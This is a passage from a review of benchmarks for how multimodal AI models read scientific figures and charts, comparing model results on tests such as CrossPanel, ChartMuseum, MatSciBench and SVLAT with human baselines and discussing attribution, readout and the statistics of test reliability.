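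PlotGround also suggests that models differ in how well they read figures. Zhang and colleagues told each model which panel to use and asked for one value, so their questions require less attribution than CrossPanel's. Scores still ranged across almost 59 points. All 16 models gave a number for every question, so differences in willingness to answer can't explain the spread.

The audit judges readout at the place the model chose, even if it was the wrong place. In one figure about human and mouse cells, Qwen3.5-35B chose the human group instead of the mouse group the question required, but correctly found the longest bar in the human group's plot. The audit counts this as an attribution error and a correct readout. In another case, the model made only a readout error. It correctly chose the material with the lowest glass-transition temperature, but said that the material's X-ray pattern lost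 its sharp peaks at 150–200°C instead of 200–230°C.

Attribution errors are harder to tell apart from reading errors in dependent questions, because a model that misreads the first panel may then choose the wrong object.

### Giving models the right context

Lu and colleagues tested whether the right context would fix these errors. On 57 questions, they either told the model which object and condition to look for or gave it only a generic reminder. They never revealed the value itself. They also varied whether the model saw the full figure alone or with four overlapping sections of it. The table shows on how many questions Qwen3.5-35B read the right value at the right place.

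| | Full figure | Full figure and sections |
|---|---|---|
| Generic reminder | 29 | 30 |
| Correct object and condition | 42 | 39 |

The context alone raised Qwen3.5-35B's success rate by 22.8 percentage points (95% interval 10.5 to 36.8), and the extra sections made almost no difference. The hint repaired a net 13 of the 28 readings that the model originally failed, leaving 15 failures even when the model was told what to look for. Both steps therefore matter. On dependent questions, however, the hint also removes the need for the first reading, so it may repair more than attribution.

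The smaller Qwen3.5-4B benefited from both kinds of help. Its correct readings rose from 25 to 32 with the hint and to 36 with the hint and the sections. In one figure, with the hint alone, it found the right treatment group but misread the group's median as about zero. With the sections alone, it still looked at the wrong group. With both, it chose the right group and read the median as about 0.5.

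Qwen3.5-4B's results also show that accuracy can be a poor measure of how well a model reads a figure. With the generic reminder and the full figure, it gave 32 correct answers but only 25 correct readings, so at least seven correct answers came without a correct reading. The hint added seven correct readings but no correct answers, so a test that recorded only the answers would have missed the improvement.

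More inspection doesn't reliably solve the problem for newer models either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models tools for running code and examining images, and asks each of 161 questions about scientific images three times. In early November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, answering 103 questions correctly all three times, while GPT-6 Astra answered 101. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol, but scored 60% to GPT-6.1 Sol's 59%.

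Artificial Analysis also found that models solved similar numbers of questions at least once, but the top scorers were much more consistent. Part of the spread in top scores therefore comes from how reliably models repeat a success.

### Removing the figure and reordering the options

Differences in accuracy on CrossPanel come almost entirely from how well models use the figures. Lu and colleagues asked six models 247 questions with and without the image, each time with the options in four different orders.

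| | With image | Without image | Correct in all four orders, with image | Changed answer between orders, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 67.3% | 34.5% | 48.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 53.5% | 31.1% | 33.2% | 48.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 43.3% | 30.6% | 21.9% | 59.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 39.0% | 30.1% | 19.4% | 58.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 38.6% | 33.5% | 16.6% | 61.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36.1% | 31.2% | 14.6% | 67.2% |

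Without the image, the models scored within 4.5 points of one another and slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. With the image, their scores spanned 31 points. The two InternVL models gained only about 5 points from the image, and the 95% intervals for those gains include zero.

Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same when individual answers change. Qwen3.5-35B scored between 66.8% and 67.6% in all four orders, but changed its answer at least once on a third of the questions.

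The wording of the answer options also affects scores. The main test uses shortened options that give only the end result. When Lu and colleagues restored the longer descriptions, Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy rose by about 8 points with the image and 7 without it. The longer descriptions therefore contained clues that had little to do with reading the figure.

Writing out the evidence may help models reach the right answer. When Lu and colleagues asked for only the answer, without a brief explanation, accuracy fell by 19 points for Qwen3.5-35B and 17 points for Qwen3.5-4B, but by only 3 for GLM-4.6V-Flash. We expect explanations to help most when a model can read the evidence and has to keep track of several findings.

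### Printed and plotted information

Reading a printed number is much easier for models than estimating a plotted one. *ChartMuseum* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this difference with 1,162 questions about charts from research papers, infographics and other sources. Thirteen computer scientists wrote the questions without help from models. They left out simple descriptive questions and "why" and "how" questions, so the test consists mainly of inference questions.

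Claude 3.7 Sonnet copied the text and printed numbers from each chart without seeing the question, then answered the question from this text alone. On the older test ChartQA, it scored 74.1% this way and 87.4% from the images. On ChartMuseum, it scored 15.2% from the text and 61.3% from the images. Many of ChartQA's questions therefore test reading and reasoning about printed text more than interpreting plotted shapes.

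Tang and colleagues also sorted ChartMuseum's questions by the kind of reasoning they require. The table gives the results of 21 models on the main test set.

| Reasoning required | Questions | Mean | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly visual | 510 | 33.9% | 41.1 points | 12.8 |
| Both visual and textual | 133 | 41.4% | 52.7 points | 15.2 |
| Either visual or textual | 234 | 48.7% | 53.4 points | 15.7 |
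| Mainly textual | 123 | 65.0% | 60.1 points | 18.7 |

These models scored lowest on visual questions, but their scores also varied least on them. The spread was also smallest in log-odds, with a range of 2.1 for visual questions and 3.0 for textual ones. A step that causes many errors is therefore not necessarily the one that separates models. These models date from early 2025 or before, and the best answered only 53.3% of the visual questions correctly. Visual questions may separate newer models better, as their difficulty would predict.

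Tang and colleagues examined 50 errors each from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leaving out mainly textual questions. Choosing the wrong symbol, for example by mismatching a colour with the legend, contributed to 34% of Claude's errors and 28% of Gemini's, although only about 20% of the questions involved choosing a symbol. Mistakes in textual reasoning contributed to 6% of Claude's errors and 2% of Gemini's.

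Claude also made strategy errors in 16% of cases, such as estimating exact values when comparing the shapes would have been enough. Letting it reason at length before answering raised its overall score by only 1.4 points, to 61.7%, and its score on the textual questions fell slightly.

The same pattern appears in textbook problems, which require more scientific knowledge. In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,340 problems from materials science textbooks, 315 of them with images. They sorted 781 errors on the image problems by cause.

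| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Extracting data from the image | 68.9% |
| Knowledge of materials science | 16.9% |
| Calculation | 6.9% |
| Spatial and geometric reasoning | 4.1% |
| Understanding the problem | 3.2% |

Data extraction caused most of every model's errors, from 62.6% to 78.0%. These percentages exclude ambiguous answers, unreadable answers and formatting errors, which may make up a third of the about 1,200 wrong answers the seven multimodal models gave to the image problems.

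These shares also don't measure how good models would be at the later steps if they read every figure correctly. A model that misreads 40% of figures and independently makes reasoning errors on 20% of problems would fail 52% of the problems. If each failure counts only under its earliest error, reading would account for 77% of the failures and reasoning for 23%. If the model then got better at reading, some reasoning errors that the misreadings had hidden would start to count.

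The results by image type support the emphasis on reading the image as a source of error. Accuracy was 66.5% on problems with data tables but only 26.8% on problems with mechanical plots, such as stress-strain curves. The model can read numbers directly from a table but has to estimate them from a plot to within 5%.

The seven models averaged 69.7% on text-only problems and 45.8% on problems with images, but the range of their scores was nearly the same, at 12.5 and 13.0 points respectively. As with CrossPanel's dependent questions, the added difficulty lowered every model's score by a broadly similar amount.

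### Adding panels without adding meaning

Synthetic figures make it easier to separate reading from scientific knowledge. Evans and colleagues generated 200 figures with one or more panels and labelled them with random words and formulas from research papers. Because the labels are unrelated to the data, a model can't use knowledge of the subject to guess the answer.

Several versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude were tested on three levels of question. A fourth level, which requires outside knowledge, was left for future work. The first level includes identifying the type of plot and counting bars. The second involves finding the average of the plotted data, and the third involves recognizing patterns, such as whether a distribution is symmetric.

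As panels were added to a figure, the cheapest GPT version and Claude Haiku became much worse at identifying plot types, while Gemini Flash-Lite and a more expensive GPT version remained fairly stable. Extra panels can therefore widen the spread of scores between models even on a lookup question.

All the models counted small numbers of bars accurately but tended to undercount large numbers. Most made more mistakes copying y-axis labels than x-axis labels, perhaps because the y-axis text is vertical. Versions with more reasoning generally estimated averages better, so extra reasoning can help models read values from figures.

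None of the questions requires combining values from several panels, so this study can't measure how much harder that step is. *MMCR* (2025), an older test that uses pages from scientific papers, provides some evidence. GPT-4o and an open Qwen model answered about two-thirds of the questions about text correctly, but most of the six models tested scored below 50% when they had to combine figures with text, figures with tables, or several figures. These questions differ in more than the number of sources, so the drop doesn't measure only the difficulty of combining evidence.

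### The cost of finding the figure

In practice, a model may have to find a figure before reading it. Laurent and colleagues measure the effect of this extra step with FigQA2, the part of LABBench2 in which models answer the same 101 questions with the image, the paper's PDF or neither. The biologists who wrote the questions had to make sure that the answer appeared only in the figure, not in the paper's text. A related set of 100 questions does the same for tables.

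The table gives the best score in each condition on Laurent and colleagues' leaderboard, which was last updated in March 2026, according to the *Benchmarks* page of the company Edison Scientific.

| | Image | Paper PDF | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures (FigQA2) | 66.3% | 64.4% | 42.6% |
| Tables (TableQA2) | 95.0% | 88.0% | 70.0% |

GPT-5.2 had the best score on figures in all three conditions. With the PDF instead of the image, it scored 64.4%, only 1.9 points lower, a difference of two questions that could easily be chance. With neither, its score fell another 21.8 points to 42.6%. If it could answer only after finding the right paper, and reading was then as easy as with the PDF, it found the paper about 42.6 / 64.4 = 66% of the time.

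Laurent and colleagues report that current models struggle both to find the right source and to locate a figure within a long document. For the best scores on figures, nearly all of the measured loss in score comes from having to find the source. Weaker models may lose more when they have to search the PDF.

Even when models received the image, the best score was 28.7 points lower for figures than for tables. This gap gives a rough idea of how much scores drop when models have to read plotted information, but reading may not explain all of it because the questions and the leading models also differ.

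FigQA2 has only 101 questions, so small differences in scores mean little. In the original results, GPT-5.2 scored 56.4% on the images without tools. In a June 2026 rerun of Laurent and colleagues' test, it scored 52.5%, with a standard error of 5 points. The leaderboard's 66.3% probably comes from a run with tools. If so, access to tools changed the score more than replacing the image with the PDF did.

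### When knowledge helps and when it replaces looking

Many of these tests deliberately limit how much scientific knowledge a model needs. CrossPanel supplies the necessary definitions, ChartMuseum avoids "why" questions, and the synthetic figures have meaningless labels. This makes reading errors easier to isolate, but it may exaggerate how much reading matters on insight questions. MatSciBench requires more knowledge, and knowledge gaps were the second most common cause of errors on its image problems. On its text-only problems, the main causes were knowledge gaps, calculation errors and misunderstandings of the problem.

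Knowledge can help with reading a figure as well as interpreting it. Someone who knows the usual strength of steel may notice that a value is ten times too high and check the axis again. Knowing how scientists run an experiment can help a model work out which group is the control. The hints in CrossPanel improved readings by supplying this kind of context, which a knowledgeable reader might sometimes infer without the hints.

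But a model can also use the same knowledge instead of looking at the figure, as when some models invented plausible text for SciFigBench's blurred labels. On an insight question about the invented plot of two image classifiers, a model might expect a new method to reduce forgetting because papers usually present new methods as improvements. It would answer incorrectly, because both methods lose 30 points. In a published figure, the same expectation would often lead to the right answer, since authors usually choose figures that support their claims. A test therefore needs some figures that don't show the expected result, to distinguish models that read figures carefully from those that rely on this expectation.

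## How people score on the same kinds of question

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same items that the models answered. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a model that scores 60% reads figures badly or the questions are hard. Human results can also show whether people's scores vary widely on a type of question, even if models' scores don't. But researchers collect baselines in very different ways, so a claim that a model is "better than people" can mean different things.

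### Collecting a human baseline

Wang and colleagues recruited in-house participants for CharXiv, gave them the same questions and instructions as the models, and graded their answers the same way. Many other researchers recruit through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. For *CHART-6*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) paid 50 people $15.50 an hour to answer 25 chart questions each.

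People's scores vary a lot, so a baseline from only a few people is imprecise. If scores have a standard deviation of s, the average score of n people has a standard error of s / √n. With s = 14 points, which is realistic for a test of this kind, the standard error is 14 points for one person, 6 for five people and 2.6 for thirty. SPIQA's human score came from a single AI researcher, so another researcher could easily have scored 10 points higher or lower.

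People's scores also depend on time and effort. The Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT) is a widely used set of 53 questions about 12 charts. In *Visualization Literacy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2024) compared models on it with 199 people who had 25 seconds per question. The people averaged 66.7%, with scores from 33.9% to 94.3%. Random guessing would score 33%, so Li and colleagues suspect that the lowest scores reflect a lack of effort.

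With a range this wide, comparing a model with the average person can lead to a different conclusion than comparing it with the best person. A model that scored 80% would be well above the average and well below the best. Some baselines use a group's majority answer, which is usually more accurate than the average member's answer. If five people each have an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority will be right 94% of the time. The advantage is smaller when people tend to make the same mistakes.

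Some researchers also correct scores for guessing. With R right answers, W wrong answers and k options per question, the corrected score is

S = R − W / (k − 1).

*Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026) reports a corrected VLAT average of 53.1% for 199 people, apparently the same group that averaged 66.7% before correction. Comparing a model's uncorrected score with the corrected human average would overstate the model's performance relative to people by almost 14 points.

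### Baselines on research charts

The table compares people's scores on CharXiv with those of GPT-4o, the best model in the original 2024 results.

| Questions | People | GPT-4o | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All descriptive | 92.1% | 84.5% | 7.7 points |
| Counting all labelled ticks | 92.9% | 59.8% | 33.0 points |
| All reasoning | 80.5% | 47.1% | 33.4 points |
| Answer is text in the chart | 77.3% | 50.0% | 27.3 points |
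| Answer is another short phrase | 77.8% | 61.6% | 16.2 points |
| Answer is a number in the chart | 84.9% | 47.8% | 37.1 points |
| Answer is a number to work out | 83.4% | 34.5% | 48.9 points |

People scored lower on the reasoning questions than on the descriptive ones, but the gap was much smaller than GPT-4o's. Among the reasoning questions, GPT-4o scored lowest on those that required working out a number, while people scored slightly higher on numbers than on text. The results include only one human score per category, so they don't show how much scores varied from person to person.

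Newer models have matched or passed the human score on the reasoning questions. Claude Opus 4.8 equalled it without tools, and Claude Fable 5 beat it by 8 points without tools and 13 with them. The human score is the average for Wang and colleagues' participants, and a careful specialist with plenty of time might have scored higher.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people fell short of 100% because of faulty automatic grading or their own mistakes. Fable 5 scored 93.5% with tools, so at most 6.5% of the questions have reference answers that no careful reader could match. Those questions could explain no more than a third of the 19.5% that people got wrong, assuming that the grading was equally strict for both and that the model had not learned faulty answers in training. The rest were probably real mistakes, or correct answers that the automatic grader rejected because of their wording.

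People scored 93.0% on ChartMuseum, almost 32 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored in 2025. People answered nearly all of the questions correctly, so ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers can't explain much of that gap.

### A test of scientific visualizations

CharXiv and VLAT consist of charts, but scientific figures also include simulations, scans and anatomical drawings. Do and colleagues designed SVLAT, the Scientific Visualization Literacy Assessment Test, to measure how well the general public reads these. Its 49 items cover 18 visualizations, such as a hurricane forecast, the airflow in a tornado and the nerve fibres of a brain. Some are short animations, and all have captions that give any scientific background the questions require. Most items have four options, seven are true/false, and participants can skip an item they are unsure about.

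The team began with 71 items. Five visualization experts rated how essential each one was, which gives a content validity ratio of

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2),

where nₑ of the N experts call the item essential. An item that four of the five support scores (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. The team dropped items with negative ratios, near-duplicates and a visualization with blurred labels. In a pilot with 30 people, the median score was 48 out of 59, so the team removed some items and made others harder, often by writing more plausible distractors.

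They then gave the remaining 51 items to 500 people from Prolific. They excluded eight people whose screens were too small, four who clicked through too quickly and three who were unusually fast and skipped many items. They kept people with low scores because removing them could have distorted the spread. Of the 485 people who remained, 67% had at least a bachelor's degree, so they may have scored higher than the general public would.

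The average score was 35.2 out of 51 (69%), with a standard deviation of 7.1 (13.9 percentage points). Scores ranged from 13 to 48. The average completion time was 37 minutes. Do and colleagues later removed the two hardest items, which gave little information about ability, leaving 49 in the final version.

Reliability measures how consistently the items rank people. One common measure is Cronbach's alpha,

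α = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of total scores),

where k is the number of items. If people who do well on one item tend to do well on others, the total scores vary more and alpha rises. SVLAT's alpha is 0.81, and a related measure, McDonald's omega, is 0.82. Roughly speaking, about 80% of the variance in scores reflects consistent differences between people and the rest is noise. The standard error of one person's score is about 7.1 × √(1 − 0.81) = 3.1 answers, so two people who are three answers apart may be equally able.

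### Do harder tasks spread people more?

SVLAT is useful for testing whether more complex tasks spread scores more, because the same people answered questions on 11 types of task. Do and colleagues do not give a standard deviation for each type, but for each item they publish its correlation with the rest of the test and a, the steepness of its item response curve. If a share p of people answer an item correctly, the curve's slope is about

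slope ≈ a × p × (1 − p).

The slope estimates how much the chance of a correct answer rises when ability rises by one standard deviation. The table averages these measures over the final 49 items. The published shares of correct answers appear to leave out skipped questions.

| Task | Items | Correct | Correlation with rest of test | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether something is present | 3 | 81% | 0.15 | 11 points |
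| Counting | 3 | 86% | 0.25 | 13 points |
| Finding a trend | 11 | 76% | 0.25 | 13 points |
| Finding a repeated pattern | 2 | 74% | 0.37 | 20 points |
| Judging position or direction | 4 | 89% | 0.25 | 11 points |
| Judging relative position | 6 | 81% | 0.25 | 13 points |
| Judging whether things intersect | 1 | 88% | 0.27 | 11 points |
| Estimating a value | 3 | 62% | 0.28 | 16 points |
| Finding which value is larger | 11 | 74% | 0.23 | 12 points |
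| Estimating a difference or ratio | 2 | 33% | 0.20 | 12 points |
| Describing a shape | 3 | 74% | 0.25 | 14 points |

The hardest task, estimating a difference or ratio, does not separate people especially well. Finding a repeated pattern has the steepest slope, but that average comes from only two items. Grouping the tasks into SVLAT's five broader families gives more stable results. The average slope is 12 points for search and for spatial understanding, 13 for quantitative estimation, and 14 for patterns and for shapes. The slopes differ little, although the families' average scores range from 67% to 84%.

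Three questions about the same terrain map show that a harder question doesn't always separate people better. When asked for the elevation of one waypoint, 71% answered correctly, while 84% found the highest waypoint and 39% correctly estimated the difference in height between two waypoints. The slopes, which measure how well each question separates people, are 14, 19 and 15 points respectively. The difference question is an inference question and requires two readings, but it separates people only slightly better than the elevation lookup and less well than the question about the highest waypoint, which was the easiest of the three.

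These results are evidence against a general rule that people's scores vary more on more complex questions. They don't cover insight questions, because SVLAT deliberately leaves out questions that depend on outside scientific knowledge. Its most demanding items require people to work out what a visualization shows, but not what the result means for a scientific claim.

### Models on tests designed for people

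In 2024, models were often better at recognizing overall patterns than at reading individual values. Li and colleagues asked three models each VLAT question ten times and compared their average scores with those of the 199 people.

| Task | Questions | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a value | 13 | 46.1% | 33.8% | 36.1% | 62.1% |
| Finding the highest or lowest value | 12 | 68.3% | 49.1% | 67.5% | 78.2% |
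| Making comparisons | 12 | 57.5% | 75.0% | 52.5% | 64.8% |
| Finding trends or correlations | 5 | 82.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% | 77.4% |
| Finding clusters | 2 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 5.0% | 75.1% |
| Whole test | 53 | 58.6% | 54.5% | 51.8% | 66.7% |

All three models scored higher than the average person on trends and well below the average person on reading values. Two also did well on clusters, but Gemini almost always failed. The cluster category has only two questions, so it is weak evidence about models in general.

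Li and colleagues also examined why GPT-4o failed a question about which country had the lowest proportion of gold medals. The chart used orange for gold medals and a brownish-gold for another medal. GPT-4o answered correctly in one run out of ten. It was right in three runs when the researchers changed only the misleading colour, in five when they only added a dashed line to help compare the bars, and in all ten when they did both. The colour had made it harder to identify the bars for gold medals, and the small difference between bars had made their values harder to read.

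Newer models no longer lag behind the average person on this test. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 each beat the human average on 47 of the 53 questions, and Claude 4.5 did so on 40. According to *Charts-of-Thought* (2025), Bendeck and Stasko had earlier placed GPT-4 at the 16th percentile of people, about one standard deviation below the average if scores follow a bell curve.

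Scientific visualizations are a harder test for some models. Do, Ta and Wang (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Scientific Visualization Literacy*, gave SVLAT to three closed and three open models and compared their scores with those of the 485 people. Gemini scored highest and beat the human average on every subset of items they evaluated, while all three open models scored below the human baseline. The best person answered 48 of the original 51 items correctly, so a model that beats the average may still score below some people.

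The models scored highest on scientific illustrations and on search and spatial tasks. They scored poorly on quantitative estimation and on two techniques for showing flow, one using dense textures and the other using lines drawn along the direction of movement. People showed a broadly similar pattern, scoring highest on spatial and search tasks and lowest on quantitative estimation.

### Similar averages, different errors

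That similarity can disappear when researchers look at individual questions. Verma and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 or earlier on six sets of questions that people had also answered. The sets were VLAT; GGR, a short test of graph literacy with questions at Curcio's three levels; CALVI, which includes misleading charts; HOLF and HOLF-Multi, which use charts of real data; and a sample from ChartQA.

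For each question, Verma and colleagues calculated the share of people who answered correctly and the share of a model's ten attempts that were correct. They correlated the two across questions. A high correlation means the model tends to get the same questions wrong as people do.

No model can be expected to match people's results better than another group of people would. To estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two halves and correlated the halves' results. Because each half is smaller than the full group, they adjusted each correlation r with the formula 2r / (1 + r). If two halves correlate at 0.80, for example, the ceiling is 0.89.

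| Test | People | Questions per person | Closest model's correlation with people | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGR | 1,135 | 13 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| VLAT | 1,135 | 53 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| CALVI | 497 | 30 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| HOLF | 531 | 8 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| HOLF-Multi | 1,743 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| ChartQA sample | 50 | 25 | 0.43 | 0.89 |

These correlations include only questions that the model answered at least once in a valid format. Every model was far below the ceiling on every test. But when Verma and colleagues grouped the questions into reading values, arithmetic and statistical inference, GPT-4V's scores correlated strongly with people's (r = 0.94, from only a few categories). Li and colleagues found the same contrast on VLAT, where two of the models' scores correlated strongly with people's across task types but weakly across questions. People's average score in a category may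 therefore be a reasonable guide to how hard that category is for models, but it is a poor guide to which questions models will fail.

GPT-4V's gap with people also depended on how the researchers treated badly formatted answers. On the ChartQA sample, it was 6 points behind people when the researchers excluded these answers and 26 when they counted them as wrong. None of the eight models always gave a valid answer, and one did so only 32% of the time. Part of the gap between these older models and people was therefore unrelated to reading charts.

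HOLF-Multi has the most participants, so its estimates of question difficulty are precise, but each person answered only eight questions. At 50% accuracy, one person's score would have a standard error of about 18 points. Tests such as VLAT and SVLAT, in which everyone answers about 50 questions, are much better for measuring the spread of scores between people.

### Skill, knowledge and disagreement

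People's scores can differ because some are better at reading figures, some know more about the subject, or a figure has more than one reasonable interpretation. When answers are marked only right or wrong, the score combines all three effects.

In *What Lies Beneath*, Naiman, Evans and Seo (2026) found differences even on statistical questions with known answers. They generated 80 histograms from data that followed one to five overlapping bell curves. Two people and GPT-5-nano estimated each dataset's median and the number of bell curves behind it. Their typical errors on the median did not differ significantly, but one person's errors varied more than the other's or the model's. Only the more consistent person had taught statistics. Naiman and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference, but two people are too few to separate the effect of training from that of care or practice.

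For all three, the number of bell curves became harder to estimate as the true number rose. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of the figure. Two equally large bell curves with the same standard deviation σ produce only one peak unless their centres are more than 2σ apart. A reader who sees one peak and answers "one" has described the histogram sensibly, but the answer is wrong because the program used two curves. The figure may not contain enough information to find the correct number.

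Skill is the easiest of the three sources to detect. SVLAT's reliability shows that some people consistently do better than others across very different visualizations. It doesn't show why, since general scientific knowledge, familiarity with tests and willingness to concentrate could all help a person on many items.

SVLAT's captions reduce the role of domain knowledge but don't eliminate it. For example, someone who has studied insects may find the questions about dragonfly anatomy easier. In *Scientific Visualization Literacy*, Wang et al. (2026) define the skill more broadly, to include relating data to their context as well as reading, creating and criticizing visualizations. By that definition, knowledge is part of what a test should measure. Researchers could estimate its effect on scores by measuring knowledge separately, as Curcio did with schoolchildren, or by giving specialists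 and non-specialists the same items.

Another approach is to change the data so that remembered facts lead to a wrong answer. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* does this with a version of VLAT in which one option matches the chart and another matches the real world. Choosing the real-world answer suggests that the reader relied on memory. Thirty people took the test without knowing that the data were altered. Their average score was statistically equivalent to earlier VLAT averages, within a margin of 10 points, so the altered data did not make the charts much harder for people to read.

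Legitimate disagreement is the hardest to identify from scores. One SVLAT item asked which statement best described the strength of swirling in the air around a car. All five experts had rated the item essential, but only 23% of people chose the reference answer, slightly fewer than guessing would produce. People who did well on the rest of the test were no more likely than others to choose it. The item may have been ambiguous, the reference answer may have been wrong, or most people may have shared a misconception. Do and colleagues removed the item, but the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

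To find out why people miss these questions, researchers would need to have them explain their answers, and have several experts answer independently before seeing the reference answer. This is especially important for insight questions, since even co-authors of a paper often disagree about which questions matter to its main argument. If the experts agree on an answer that most other people miss, the likely cause is a lack of skill or knowledge. If the experts give different answers and can each defend theirs from the figure, marking only one correct would treat disagreement as a lack of ability.
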